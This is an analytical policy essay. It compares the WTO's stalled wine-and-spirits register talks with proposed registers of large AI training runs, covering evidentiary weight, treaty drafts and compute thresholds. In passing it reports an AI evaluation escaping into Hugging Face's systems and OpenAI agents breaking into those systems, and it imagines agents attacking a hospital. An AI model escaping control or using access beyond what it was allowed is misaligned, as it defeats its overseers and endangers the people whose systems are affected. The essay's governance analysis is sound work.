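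In a 2009 report that Mwape reproduces, the previous chair, Trevor Clarke, concluded that neither phrase settles whether all members must participate. WTO agreements often exempt some members from particular obligations, so a multilateral system need not bind all of them, and the mention of participating members does not necessarily make participation voluntary. He suggested that members agree on criteria for who must take part. The EU had suggested one such criterion in 2007, which would count members above a certain share of world trade as participants.

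The argument over "facilitate" was about how much help a register has to give. Switzerland argued that a register must add to existing protection, and that a rebuttable presumption would do so by making rights easier to defend without creating new ones. It thought a database alone would only be a source of information. The EU added that authorities would probably disregard entries they considered unreliable, and that nothing in the Joint Proposal ensured they would comply with the duty to consult.

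Supporters of the Joint Proposal answered that trademark examiners had no single place to find out which names other countries protect, and that a database would help them avoid registering trademarks that conflicted with those names. New Zealand expected more members to consult it than were obliged to. The sponsors thought anything stronger would increase protection, whereas the mandate was only to facilitate it.

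The EU pointed out that a duty to consult would also be a new obligation, and asked why a "soft" effect fell within the mandate if a stricter one did not. The United States answered that consultation would not change the existing balance of rights. That reply is persuasive only if shifting the burden of proof does change the balance, which was the point in dispute.

### The objections to a presumption

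The most detailed objections in the 2007 WTO compilation concern Hong Kong's proposal and a 2005 EU draft that the third text replaced in 2008. The EU draft gave members 18 months to object to a name, after which they could no longer refuse protection on certain grounds. The objections to this deadline no longer apply, but those about the burden of proof apply to any register with evidentiary effect.

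Argentina and New Zealand objected that a presumption would relieve the right holder of the burden of proof it had traditionally carried. They noted that TRIPS expressly reverses that burden only for patents on manufacturing processes. Opponents of the EU draft gave the example of "feta", supposing that the register covered all products. If the EU registered the name, every country that used "feta" for a kind of cheese would have to defend that usage against the registration.

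The United States and New Zealand also objected to the lack of examination. Trademarks receive an evidentiary presumption only after an office has examined them and third parties have had a chance to object, but under Hong Kong's text a name would receive one after only a paperwork check. The same objection applies to self-reported FLOP figures.

Hong Kong answered that its system bound only those that chose to join, that a party could rebut an entry at any time, and that each court's decision would apply only in its own territory. These limits address the complaint about imposing one country's law on another well, but they don't make up for the lack of examination, since a participating state's courts would still start from a claim that nobody had checked.

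Another objection was cost. Canada thought it unfair to burden the many members that produce no wine or spirits and would have no practical use for the register. The EU and India replied that, under TRIPS, a country with no patents of its own must still respect other countries' patents.

### The composite draft and the stalled talks

By the end of 2009 the two sides were closer than their texts suggest. Clarke reported that all members seemed to accept an obligation to consult the register and seemed willing to take its information into account. They still disagreed about how much weight to give that information and whether to make considering it a specific legal obligation. Some members said that in their legal systems a duty to consult would already ensure that officials gave the information appropriate weight. Others wanted minimum guidelines. For the first group, a prima facie rule may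 add little in practice to a duty to consult.

In January 2011 a small drafting group began to combine the proposals into a single text. The version in the WTO's *Multilateral System of Notification and Registration of Geographical Indications* (2011) has square brackets even in its title, marking wording that members have not agreed on. By March the draft contained more than 200 pairs of brackets, according to Saez's *WTO Talks On Geographical Indications Unable To Achieve Lift-Off* (2011). In April the chair, Darlington Mwape, called the draft "a good basis on which to continue negotiations", as Intellectual Property Watch's *No Toast Yet To Consensus On Wines And Spirits Geographical Indications* (2011) reported. Slides by a WTO official, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, listed legal effect and participation as the remaining differences.

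Members do not appear to have agreed on a text since then, and no such register appears to be in operation as of early December 2026, more than 30 years after the mandate. The dispute over evidence was not the only obstacle, because the register was also tied to other bargains. The 2008 text was packaged with demands for disclosing the origin of genetic resources in patent applications and for stronger protection of the names of all products. Progress also depended on the Doha Round, which stalled. Still, the history shows that the weight of an entry can remain unresolved for decades, even when a treaty commits members to negotiate a register and they broadly accept a duty to consult it.

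### Three clauses for training runs

The clauses in the table adapt the WTO proposals to training runs. No government has proposed them.

| Register | WTO text it adapts | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory evidentiary register | TN/C/W/52 | Every member state shall require developers to report each training run above the threshold, and its courts and authorities shall treat an entry, in the absence of proof to the contrary, as prima facie evidence of who carried out the run, when, and with how much computation. |
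| Participants-only register | Hong Kong's TN/IP/W/8 | In states that have joined the register, and only there, courts and authorities shall accept an entry as prima facie evidence of who carried out a training run, when, and with how much computation, unless the other party produces evidence to the contrary. |
| Information-only register | Joint Proposal, TN/IP/W/10 | States that have joined the register shall ensure that their authorities consult it before deciding on a registered training run, and shall give an entry whatever weight their own law provides, while other states may consult it but need not. |

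The first clause adds a reporting duty that the WTO text lacks. The third clause keeps the Joint Proposal's duty to consult. Changing the first "shall" in that clause to "may" would produce the weakest form of the information-only register.

The first two clauses would probably differ less for an AI register than they did in the WTO. The WTO had more than 150 members that had joined for other reasons, so a rule binding all of them would have reached governments that did not want the register. A new treaty on training runs would bind only the states that signed it. Entries would then count as evidence in the same countries under either clause, and the main remaining difference would be the duty to report. The choice between binding all members and binding only volunteers would matter again if governments attached the register to an existing organisation with many members.

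### Who gains from an entry

The main difference between the two cases is that the presumption helps a wine producer but may burden an AI developer. Suppose a company abroad applies to register a trademark containing "Bordeaux", and the region's producers oppose it. Under a prima facie rule, the producers can cite the register instead of proving that Bordeaux meets the definition, and the applicant has to find evidence to the contrary. In the earlier example of the missing safety plan, the entry helps the regulator, who can use it as evidence against the developer that supplied it.

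The WTO texts could leave filing optional because producers want their names on the register. The United States worried that governments would register too many, perhaps tens of thousands from the EU alone. Developers subject to a compute threshold, by contrast, have an incentive to stay off the register or to report a figure below the threshold. The strength of that incentive depends on the penalties and the chance of detection.

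False entries would also be harder to expose in a register of training runs. A company that has sold cheese as "feta" for years can show from its own records and its local market that the name is generic there, but someone who doubts a developer's FLOP figure usually needs the developer's logs. Rebuttal is a reasonable safeguard in the wine case because the people who lose from an entry often have evidence against it, which they often would not have for training runs.

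The objection to shifting the burden is much weaker, however, when a regulator uses an entry against the developer that filed it. Argentina and New Zealand objected to relieving the party that claims a right of the burden. Here the burden of producing evidence would move to the developer, which holds the records.

The wine objections apply in full when a developer relies on its own entry, for example to get a model into a foreign market, because it then benefits from an unexamined claim just as a wine producer would. A drafter could let regulators use an unverified total against the developer but not let the developer benefit from it. None of the WTO texts makes that distinction, perhaps because their drafters expected the party benefiting from an entry to be the one behind it.

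States' interests may also be reversed. Canada complained that countries that produce no wine would pay for a system that served only producers. But a country that hosts no large training runs could use the register to apply its law to imported models without having to prove what happened in a data centre abroad. The burden of reporting would fall on the few countries that host the runs, so they would have the most reason to prefer the Joint Proposal's approach.

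## The case for mandatory notification with evidentiary effect

Several authors argue that developers should have to report large training runs, mostly because governments know little about them. A government usually learns only what a developer chooses to disclose about its model, often after training is over. None of these authors appears to argue that a register entry should also be prima facie evidence, so the case for giving entries that effect rests on analogy.

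### The national registries

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) published an early version of the argument, *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They wanted each government to set a threshold slightly above GPT-4. Developers of larger models would have to tell a secure government office, in confidence, each model’s size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful. A developer that made a deceptive disclosure would at least lose its registration, which would in effect take the model off the market.

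Supporters argue that a compulsory register separates scrupulous developers from the rest. Registration places little burden on an honest company, so a company that evades it deserves a closer look. They accept that most companies that comply will mean no harm. The argument works only if registration is compulsory, because a company missing from a voluntary register has done nothing suspicious.

McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, worked out the details a year later. They suggest, for illustration, registering any model that is trained with at least 10^26 FLOP or 10^14 tokens, or that uses at least 10^12 parameters while running. For models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the computation threshold falls to 10^23 FLOP. The example run meets only the computation threshold, since it has less than half the tokens and half the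 parameters that would require registration. If the developer cut the run's computation by a fifth, to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not have to register the model.

Neither group wants licensing yet. McKernon and colleagues think licences suit mature industries, where regulators know which precautions reduce the risk. Methods for testing and securing AI models have not reached that stage, so a licence would slow releases and enforce standards whose effects nobody understands well. Hadfield and her co-authors call registration a foundation for licensing, if policymakers later decide it is needed. Developers may not find that reassuring. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also say it could make licensing, mandatory off-switches and audits possible.

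Both proposals enforce registration when a model is deployed rather than when its training begins. McKernon and colleagues chose deployment because early entries are less reliable and because developers train many models that they never release. But their comparisons with other industries support earlier registration. US rules require registration of new drugs before clinical trials and of pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear facilities register from the design phase. They say the common principle is that registration comes before a product can harm the public.

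They concede that a model could cause harm before deployment, by escaping control during testing or through a leak, and that governments should eventually see models during development. In 2024 they thought this would require far more government infrastructure and developer cooperation than registration at release. July's escape from an OpenAI evaluation into Hugging Face's systems makes it harder to justify waiting. A register of training runs is therefore an extension they foresaw but have not proposed.

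### From national registers to draft treaties

A national register leaves a gap because developers can train abroad. McKernon and colleagues would narrow this gap through mutual recognition, so that registering in one country meets another's reporting requirements. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals that go further. The reasons they collect for a treaty are that the hardware supply chain is global, the harms cross borders, and governments that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

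No existing treaty imposes the duty to notify, so supporters of a mandatory register would need a new agreement. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding treaty on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no obligation directed at general-purpose models.

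The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Its *Article IV*, in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, lets states allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without reporting them. It requires states to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency before they start, and to forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10^23 FLOP.

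The example run is 120 times over the ban's threshold, but a run one two-hundredth of its size, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall below it and need the agency's approval. The developer's government sends the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total computation. It also gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data, and the agency may refuse the run if that access is inadequate. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. The computation would then take about eleven hours on the machines used for the example run.

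Approval by silence can be stricter than plain notification. The agency can extend the 30 days by announcing that it needs more time, and the text sets no limit on the number of extensions. The government can appeal against excessive delay to the agency's director or executive council, but the agency could still hold up a run it disliked for months without refusing it.

The version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the same thresholds, but silence does not count as approval. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

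*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate AI systems from 10^21 FLOP. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty has no clause on reporting individual training runs. An international authority could therefore know where a developer's hardware was but not what the developer was training on it.

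Anthony Aguirre's plan, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), is the only one of these treaty plans that would permit the example run. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and have a US agency register every run estimated to exceed 10^25. The hardware's custodian would separately report how much computation the hardware had performed, first to the national agency and later to an international one as well. The authorities would then have both an estimate made before the run and a report made after it.

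| Proposal | Who reports what | Reporting starts at | Ban starts at | Permission to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues | Developers report models before release | 10^26 FLOP | No ban | Not needed |
| MIRI, website version | States report runs before they start | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Needed, but 30 days' silence is enough |
| MIRI, paper version | States report runs before they start | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Needed in writing from US and Chinese inspectors |
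| Miotti | States report large concentrations of hardware | No duty to report runs | 10^24 FLOP | Left to national rules |
| Aguirre | Developers register runs; hardware custodians report computation performed | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Needed for the most capable class of system |

### Why some supporters think notice is too weak

In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI says it would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but developers learn a system's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. They can estimate computation beforehand, so a rule based on computation can stop a run in time. On this view, notifying an authority that has no power to act is nearly useless, because the register entry will mainly help whoever investigates afterwards.

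Many of the treaty authors agree. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four include approval by an authority before training, and five include reports on how operators use their computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects national governments to introduce the approvals and explores how an international agency could harmonise and monitor those regimes. Aguirre would require only registration before training for a system that is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but an approved safety and security plan for one that is strong in all three. His scheme therefore requires a developer to predict how capable a system will be, which MIRI thinks nobody can do.

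An approval rule also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must satisfy the authority before the example run can go ahead. Under a register alone, an authority that wants to stop the run must find a legal ground and support it. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over this burden. One side, represented by Miotti and Akash Wasil, would make developers supply "affirmative evidence of safety", while the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous.

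Both camps start from the same weakness in AI testing. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. McKernon and colleagues conclude from the immaturity of testing that regulators are not ready to license models, while MIRI concludes that developers should not train the largest ones. The choice between these conclusions depends on how likely a training run is to cause irreversible harm before the model's release. Someone who thinks that likely has good reason to insist on approval and will probably care little about the evidentiary weight of a register entry. Evidentiary effect matters more to people who expect most large runs to go ahead and want the law to apply to them afterwards.

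### What evidentiary effect would add

Evidentiary effect would let courts and authorities that never received the notice rely on it without having to establish the same facts themselves. Suppose a country requires safety plans only for runs that began after 1 March, and its regulator sues the developer of the example run, which took place abroad. The developer says the run started in February. The regulator cannot search a foreign data centre, but under the first of the model clauses adapted from the WTO texts, it could submit the register entry, which gives a start date of 10 April. The court would then accept that date unless the developer produced logs showing an earlier start.

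The same rule would make inconsistent filings riskier. A developer that reports separately to several governments can give each a different figure, and the governments may not notice. If a single entry counted in every member state, a figure the developer chose to escape one country's rules would also count in the others.

An entry could reasonably establish four kinds of fact. The first is who carried out the run, which a registrar can check against company records. The second is where it took place. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the location, amount and allocation of computing resources among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. The version in MIRI's paper would provide a second source for location, because states would also have to file a list of all chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and update it every 90 days.

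The third kind is dates, although the start and end dates of the run are only provisional until the developer or the data centre confirms them.

Computation is the fourth and hardest, partly because the drafts use different units. MIRI's paper version converts operations to a 16-bit format, or counts them in the format the developer used if that gives a higher total. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation but does not explain how to convert the 16-bit or 8-bit operations that developers often use in training. An entry of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP proves very little until the treaty fixes the unit.

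No entry could establish that a model is safe or what it can do. If a developer files before training, there is no finished model to examine. The size of the run does not establish these things either. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the model from the example run with 4 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and about 1.3 × 10^25 a year after that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that run size is a proxy for danger and is unlikely to remain a sufficient one. It adds that some large runs may eventually be safe if their developers can make a strong enough argument.

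Entries of the kind McKernon and colleagues propose would include test results, and a court might read too much into them. A sensible rule would treat such an entry as proof only that the developer reported a certain score on a certain test. A party claiming that the score shows the model is harmless would need an expert to support that claim.

### Presumptions against the developer and for it

In the dispute over the start date, the regulator uses an entry against the developer that supplied it. MIRI's paper version has a similar but harsher rule. If someone develops AI in breach of the training limits and without authorisation, the parties "shall" assume that the aim was to create superintelligence. This is the closest any of these drafts comes to a rule of evidence, and it means the accuser would not have to prove an intention that no log would record. However, the assumption follows from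 a violation, not from a register entry. The clause also provides no way to rebut it, so a company that broke the limit by mistake would be in the same position as one that did so deliberately.

A missing entry could count against a developer too. If filing is compulsory and the registrar certifies that it has no record of a run, a court could presume that nobody reported it. The authority would still have to prove that the run took place and exceeded the threshold.

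Of the presumptions that help a developer, the safest is that it has met its duty to notify. Suppose the developer of the example run files at home a month before the run starts, and a regulator in another member state later asks whether it complied. A certified entry shows what the developer filed and when. Foreign authorities can rely on the entry with little risk, because the registrar knows both facts first-hand. Hadfield and colleagues already expect customers to ask developers for evidence of registration. A company that operates in twenty countries could satisfy all of them with one filing, which is probably its best reason to accept a mandatory register.

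A presumption about the size of a run is riskier when it favours the developer, as Aguirre's liability rules illustrate. He would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Developers of systems below a compute threshold would face ordinary liability, which in the United States requires fault. The threshold would be at most a tenth of his caps, so no more than 10^26 FLOP for training, with a second limit on the speed at which the system runs. To claim this exemption, a developer would need only supply "credible estimates" of both quantities.

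The example run is slightly too large to qualify, but an estimate of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would put it within the training limit. If that estimate were also prima facie evidence, a person injured by the system would have to disprove it using records that only the developer holds. A self-reported figure used to enter a foreign market carries the same danger.

### Whether an early estimate is too uncertain

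Opponents can draw an objection from McKernon and colleagues themselves. Before training, a developer does not know how much computation fine-tuning will take, and plans change, so it seems unfair to give legal effect to a guess.

But the developer already knows much of what goes into an early entry, including its own name and the location of the machines it has booked. It also has to budget for the computation in order to book them. Prima facie effect would not bind the developer to its estimate, since it could still use its logs to rebut the figure.

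Developers could deal with most honest changes of plan by filing corrections. McKernon and colleagues would require a complete new submission when a new version of a model exceeds the largest registered version by 20 per cent in size, computation or data. A treaty could apply the same margin to runs. If the developer of the example run decided to train on 5 × 10^13 tokens instead of 4 × 10^13, the total would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This would exceed the limit of 1.44 × 10^26 set by the 20 per cent margin, so the developer would have to file again.

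The margin alone is not enough near a threshold. An entry of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could grow to 1.08 × 10^26 without a new filing, and the register would then list the run as below 10^26 when it was above. A treaty would also need to require an amendment whenever the expected total crosses a legal threshold.

Aguirre's reports from hardware custodians suggest a further remedy. The estimate would have evidentiary effect only until the run ends, when the custodian's measured total would replace it. The estimate would then matter mainly in disputes that arise during training, when no better figure exists.

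Deciding what to count is the more serious difficulty. Aguirre excludes computation used on discarded trial models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computation used to develop the final system, including work the system did not strictly need, because narrower rules encourage developers to leave computation out. If the developer of the example run had also used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on abandoned trials, its total would be 1.2 × 10^26 under the first rule and 1.4 × 10^26 under the second. Complete logs would not resolve this difference, because both sides could agree on every operation performed and still disagree about which ones to count. The treaty would have to choose a counting rule before giving the total any legal effect.

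## The case for a voluntary register

Governments could open an information-only register before agreeing on which operations count toward a run's total, because the total would have no set legal effect. The developer of the example run could report its total with and without abandoned trials and explain the difference.

Nobody appears to have argued at length for an information-only register of training runs, so the case for one has to draw on advice about talks between the United States and China and on the record of a voluntary reporting scheme for AI companies.

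### Control, speed and cost

A government that joined a voluntary register would keep control of its own law. Its parliament would not have to change the rules of evidence, and its courts could disregard a figure filed abroad. Of the three designs, a voluntary register is the easiest to reconcile with President Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI. It might also suit China. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China has objected to measures that could stop it catching up with the United States.

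Researchers who study US-China talks recommend similarly modest arrangements. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that the two countries can sustain a dialogue on shared risks if they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow and both see some value in it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges of information over bargaining, and would postpone restrictions on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel "imposing no enforceable commitments". But all three papers discuss incidents or risk research. Governments may be less willing to share a company's plans for its next model, because these are worth more to a rival than news of an accident.

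An international register can be voluntary even if national reporting is mandatory. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for* that a US-China incident channel would first need domestic rules in both countries requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A country could likewise require its developers to report training runs at home and choose what to pass on to the register.

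Voluntary schemes can also start fairly quickly. The Group of Seven (G7) launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. A code of conduct followed that December, then a trial of the reporting form in mid-2024 and the first company reports in spring 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The OECD runs the scheme and revised it in May 2026 without a treaty amendment. WTO members have failed to set up their wine register in more than 30 years, although their talks concerned legal rights and the G7's did not.

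An entry should take a developer little work. The first OECD form had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and companies' answers ran from 9 to 60 pages. An entry for the example run consists mainly of about eight facts, all of which the developer already has.

### Who files with the OECD

The OECD's table lists 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to the end of November. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in 2025, as did Google (OECD 2025). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again in 2026, and Google probably did too.

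Most of the growth came from organisations that are unlikely to train a model with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP. RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, filed in 2026, and a South Korean preparatory school has filed in both years. Ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026 were French. The OECD had launched the new version of the form in Paris during France's G7 presidency, so encouragement from a host government may matter a good deal. The main newcomer among model developers was Cohere of Canada.

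Nine of the first 25 organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed a second report by the end of November 2026. They broke no rule, because the OECD only invites annual updates. Pledges did not reliably predict filing either. OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised in May to file under the new version, and 20 of them had a 2026 report six months later. Those that pledged included Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI, a French developer that has never appeared in the table.

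Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are also missing. The first round was open only to organisations from countries that belonged to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or had adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. That seems to have ruled out companies based in China.

### Whether developers disclose more

The OECD reports describe how companies manage risk. The first questionnaire, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations*, covers testing, security and governance but not the number, size or dates of training runs. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) sets out the company's risk categories and mentions that more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o before launch. A reader can learn something about how OpenAI works, but a ministry could not use the form to find out that a training run was under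 way.

Supporters of a voluntary register can argue that developers would disclose more if nobody could use their entries against them. The closest evidence comes from a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, where several participants objected strongly to a draft scoring system presented by researchers, according to OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says they feared that ranking "could penalise honesty and deter participation". However, they were objecting to public comparison, which companies have an obvious interest in opposing.

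The reports give the argument little support. They have no set legal effect and the OECD does not rank them, yet Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. Companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, despite having more staff to write the reports, so publicity alone may be enough to make a company cautious.

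Even if a register were for information only, anyone could still use an entry against the developer, because a court could weigh it like any other document. Companies that used the first OECD form also had to confirm that their answers were accurate and truthful, and a claimant could quote that confirmation.

Drafters who want developers to report candidly would have to bar regulators from using register entries in enforcement. Under a similar rule in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration may not use reports filed with NASA's safety reporting system to penalise the people who filed them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If a register of training runs had the same rule, a regulator suing the developer of the example run over a missing safety plan would have to prove the run's size from other evidence.

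### Uses without legal effect

Without needing a law that required it to check, a ministry in a country that hosts no large runs could look up the example run, see who trained the model and when, and question the supplier before the model reached the country's market. If AI agents broke into a hospital's systems, investigators in several countries could use the same list of recent runs to decide which companies to call.

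Governments would also gain a common reporting form, which the OECD's first round lacked. The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed were hard to compare because 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about specific models. An entry for a training run would be mostly numbers, so governments would mainly have to agree on units and counting rules, or ask for a figure under each rule. OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* expects voluntary disclosures to become a body of evidence that policymakers can compare and reuse. A later treaty could give legal effect to a form that developers already knew how to fill in.

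Reputational pressure would probably come mostly from business customers. In interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to file with the OECD, some said they used the reports to inform clients and partners, while others wanted to show that they followed international norms or were ready for regulation. Customers can also make an entry in the register a condition of a contract. The general public is a weaker audience. Even among the 110 people from the AI field surveyed by Bogen and colleagues, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

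A court that chose to consider a register entry would probably give more weight to a figure the developer filed months before a dispute than to one prepared for trial.

### States that bind one another

A participants-only register, the design in Hong Kong's WTO proposal, lets willing governments give entries evidentiary effect among themselves. A country that stays out keeps its own rules and cannot block the arrangement. Each member gives up some control over evidence but gets usable facts about training runs abroad. A government that expects to enforce its AI laws against foreign developers is better off with this design than with an information-only register.

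The value of the arrangement depends more on which states join than on how many. If ten countries without large data centres agreed to honour one another's entries, there might be no entries to honour. The drafters could reduce this problem by letting developers file even if their home governments have not joined. The first round of the OECD scheme, by contrast, limited participation by country.

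### Market access and chips as inducements

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to make joining worthwhile. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards for AI oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal is modelled partly on the international body for civil aviation and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

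Certification could require a country to make developers report training runs and to give register entries the agreed weight, though the proposal itself does not concern a register of runs. A company in an uncertified country would lose customers abroad even if its own conduct was faultless, which is unfair but would give it a strong reason to lobby its government to join. The threat would work only if the certified countries together made up a large market, and customs officers would struggle to tell whether engineers had designed a car part with help from an uncertified country's model. The excluded countries might also challenge the ban under WTO rules against discriminating between trading partners.

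Chips are easier to trace than the effects of AI on other goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would let states import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Each government could apply the same condition to companies within its country. According to the paper, many of the steps in making these chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The proposed agreement would begin with unique identifiers and a registry for chips, then add custody records and random audits.

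Neither inducement works well on the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. The United States has little to gain from access to chips that its own companies design. China would gain more, but the United States would have to offer chips that it now restricts, and Trump says he does not want to share the American lead with China. The inducements should work best on countries that import both chips and models, but those countries host fewer of the largest runs. For a country that could not buy advanced chips any other way, joining would be only formally voluntary. According to the paper itself, the plan also becomes less compelling if developers learn to spread training across many sites or need much less computation.

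### What an entry would reveal

Even a short entry would give rivals useful information. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in theory. If the developer of the example run achieved 40 per cent of that speed, the run would take about 83 million chip-hours:

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 3 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 83 million hours

The computation would take about 39,000 chips running for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $170 million. The table lists other inferences.

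| Part of the entry | What a reader could infer | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation and dates | About 39,000 chips; a cost of about $170 million | Until much larger runs are common |
| Parameters and tokens | 80 tokens per parameter, a guide to the developer's training method | Until methods change |
| Expected end date | Roughly when a new model could appear | Until the model's release |
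| Location | Which site to watch, infiltrate or sabotage | As long as the site is in use |

Once the model was on the market, a competitor could also compare its performance with the computation used to train it and estimate how efficient the developer's methods were.

Foreign governments would be more interested in the location and in which models are worth stealing or copying. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own systems on those models' outputs. A very large total in a register entry would show a would-be copier which model to target, even though the entry would contain no outputs.

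In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are most concerned with protecting models, data and code, none of which a register entry contains. They also warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. An information-only register therefore puts secrets at less risk than one with inspectors, but its figures are less reliable because nobody checks them.

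### Restricting, delaying and sealing entries

One remedy is to restrict access to parts of an entry. The registrar could publish the developer's name and the filing date, show the total to member governments, and leave the location with the host government. National AI safety institutes might be suitable readers of the restricted parts. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025) argues that the British and American institutes, which have more direct access than others to policy-relevant information, could build trust by sharing some of it with partner institutes.

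Each additional reader could leak the entries. If each of 20 governments had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33 per cent. Restricting the register to participants also weakens its other functions. Customers cannot put pressure on a developer over an entry they cannot see, and using an entry in a lawsuit would require a procedure for showing it to both sides without making it public.

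A second remedy is delayed publication. The registrar could hold back the details of the example run until the developer releases the model or a year after training ends, whichever comes first. The one-year limit is necessary because some developers may keep a model for internal use indefinitely. Delay protects the expected end date well and the training method fairly well, since methods change quickly. It does not protect the location, because the developer may use the same buildings for its next run. Outsiders would also learn of a run too late to ask questions while it is under way.

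A cryptographic commitment would fix an entry's content without revealing it. The developer writes the entry, adds a long secret random number, and puts both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The registrar publishes only the string. When the developer later discloses the entry and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published string. The developer cannot alter its figures in the meantime, because finding a different entry that produces the same string would take an impossible amount of computation.

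The secret 256-bit random number stops rivals from guessing the entry by trying every possibility. Without it, an entry might contain only a start date and a total rounded to two significant figures. There are 90 such totals for each power of ten, so three powers of ten and 365 dates give 98,550 combinations, which a computer could try in under a second.

A commitment could help in the earlier dispute over when the example run began. If the developer had filed a sealed entry on 20 February giving a start date of 15 February, it could later open the entry to show that it had not invented the date for the trial. The developer might still have filed a false date in February, since a commitment proves when someone made a claim but not that it is true.

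Developers could also abuse the method by filing two sealed entries for the same run, one for 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one for 1.2 × 10^26, and opening whichever suited them. To prevent this, the registrar would have to accept only one entry per run and set a date for opening it. If the register were purely voluntary, nobody could force a developer to open an entry, and most of the entries that were opened would probably favour the developer.

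### Developers that stay out

A company that ignores one voluntary scheme may still join another. The OECD's table shows that Meta and xAI have filed nothing in two years, which partly supports the objection that the developers of most concern would not take part in a voluntary register. But both companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The 16 original signatories promised to publish how they would manage severe risks, although the commitments did not require anyone to report a training run.

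Governments also have reason to worry about some of the companies that file. OpenAI reported to the OECD in 2025 and 2026, and its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between the two reports. A register that attracted only the companies already filing with the OECD would still cover several of the developers whose training runs governments most need to know about.

Supporters can add that a mandatory treaty would also miss many developers if their governments refused to sign it. Because the United States opposes global regulation, a voluntary register might cover more of the largest runs than a mandatory one. This argument would be much weaker if the United States and China both became willing to accept a duty to report.

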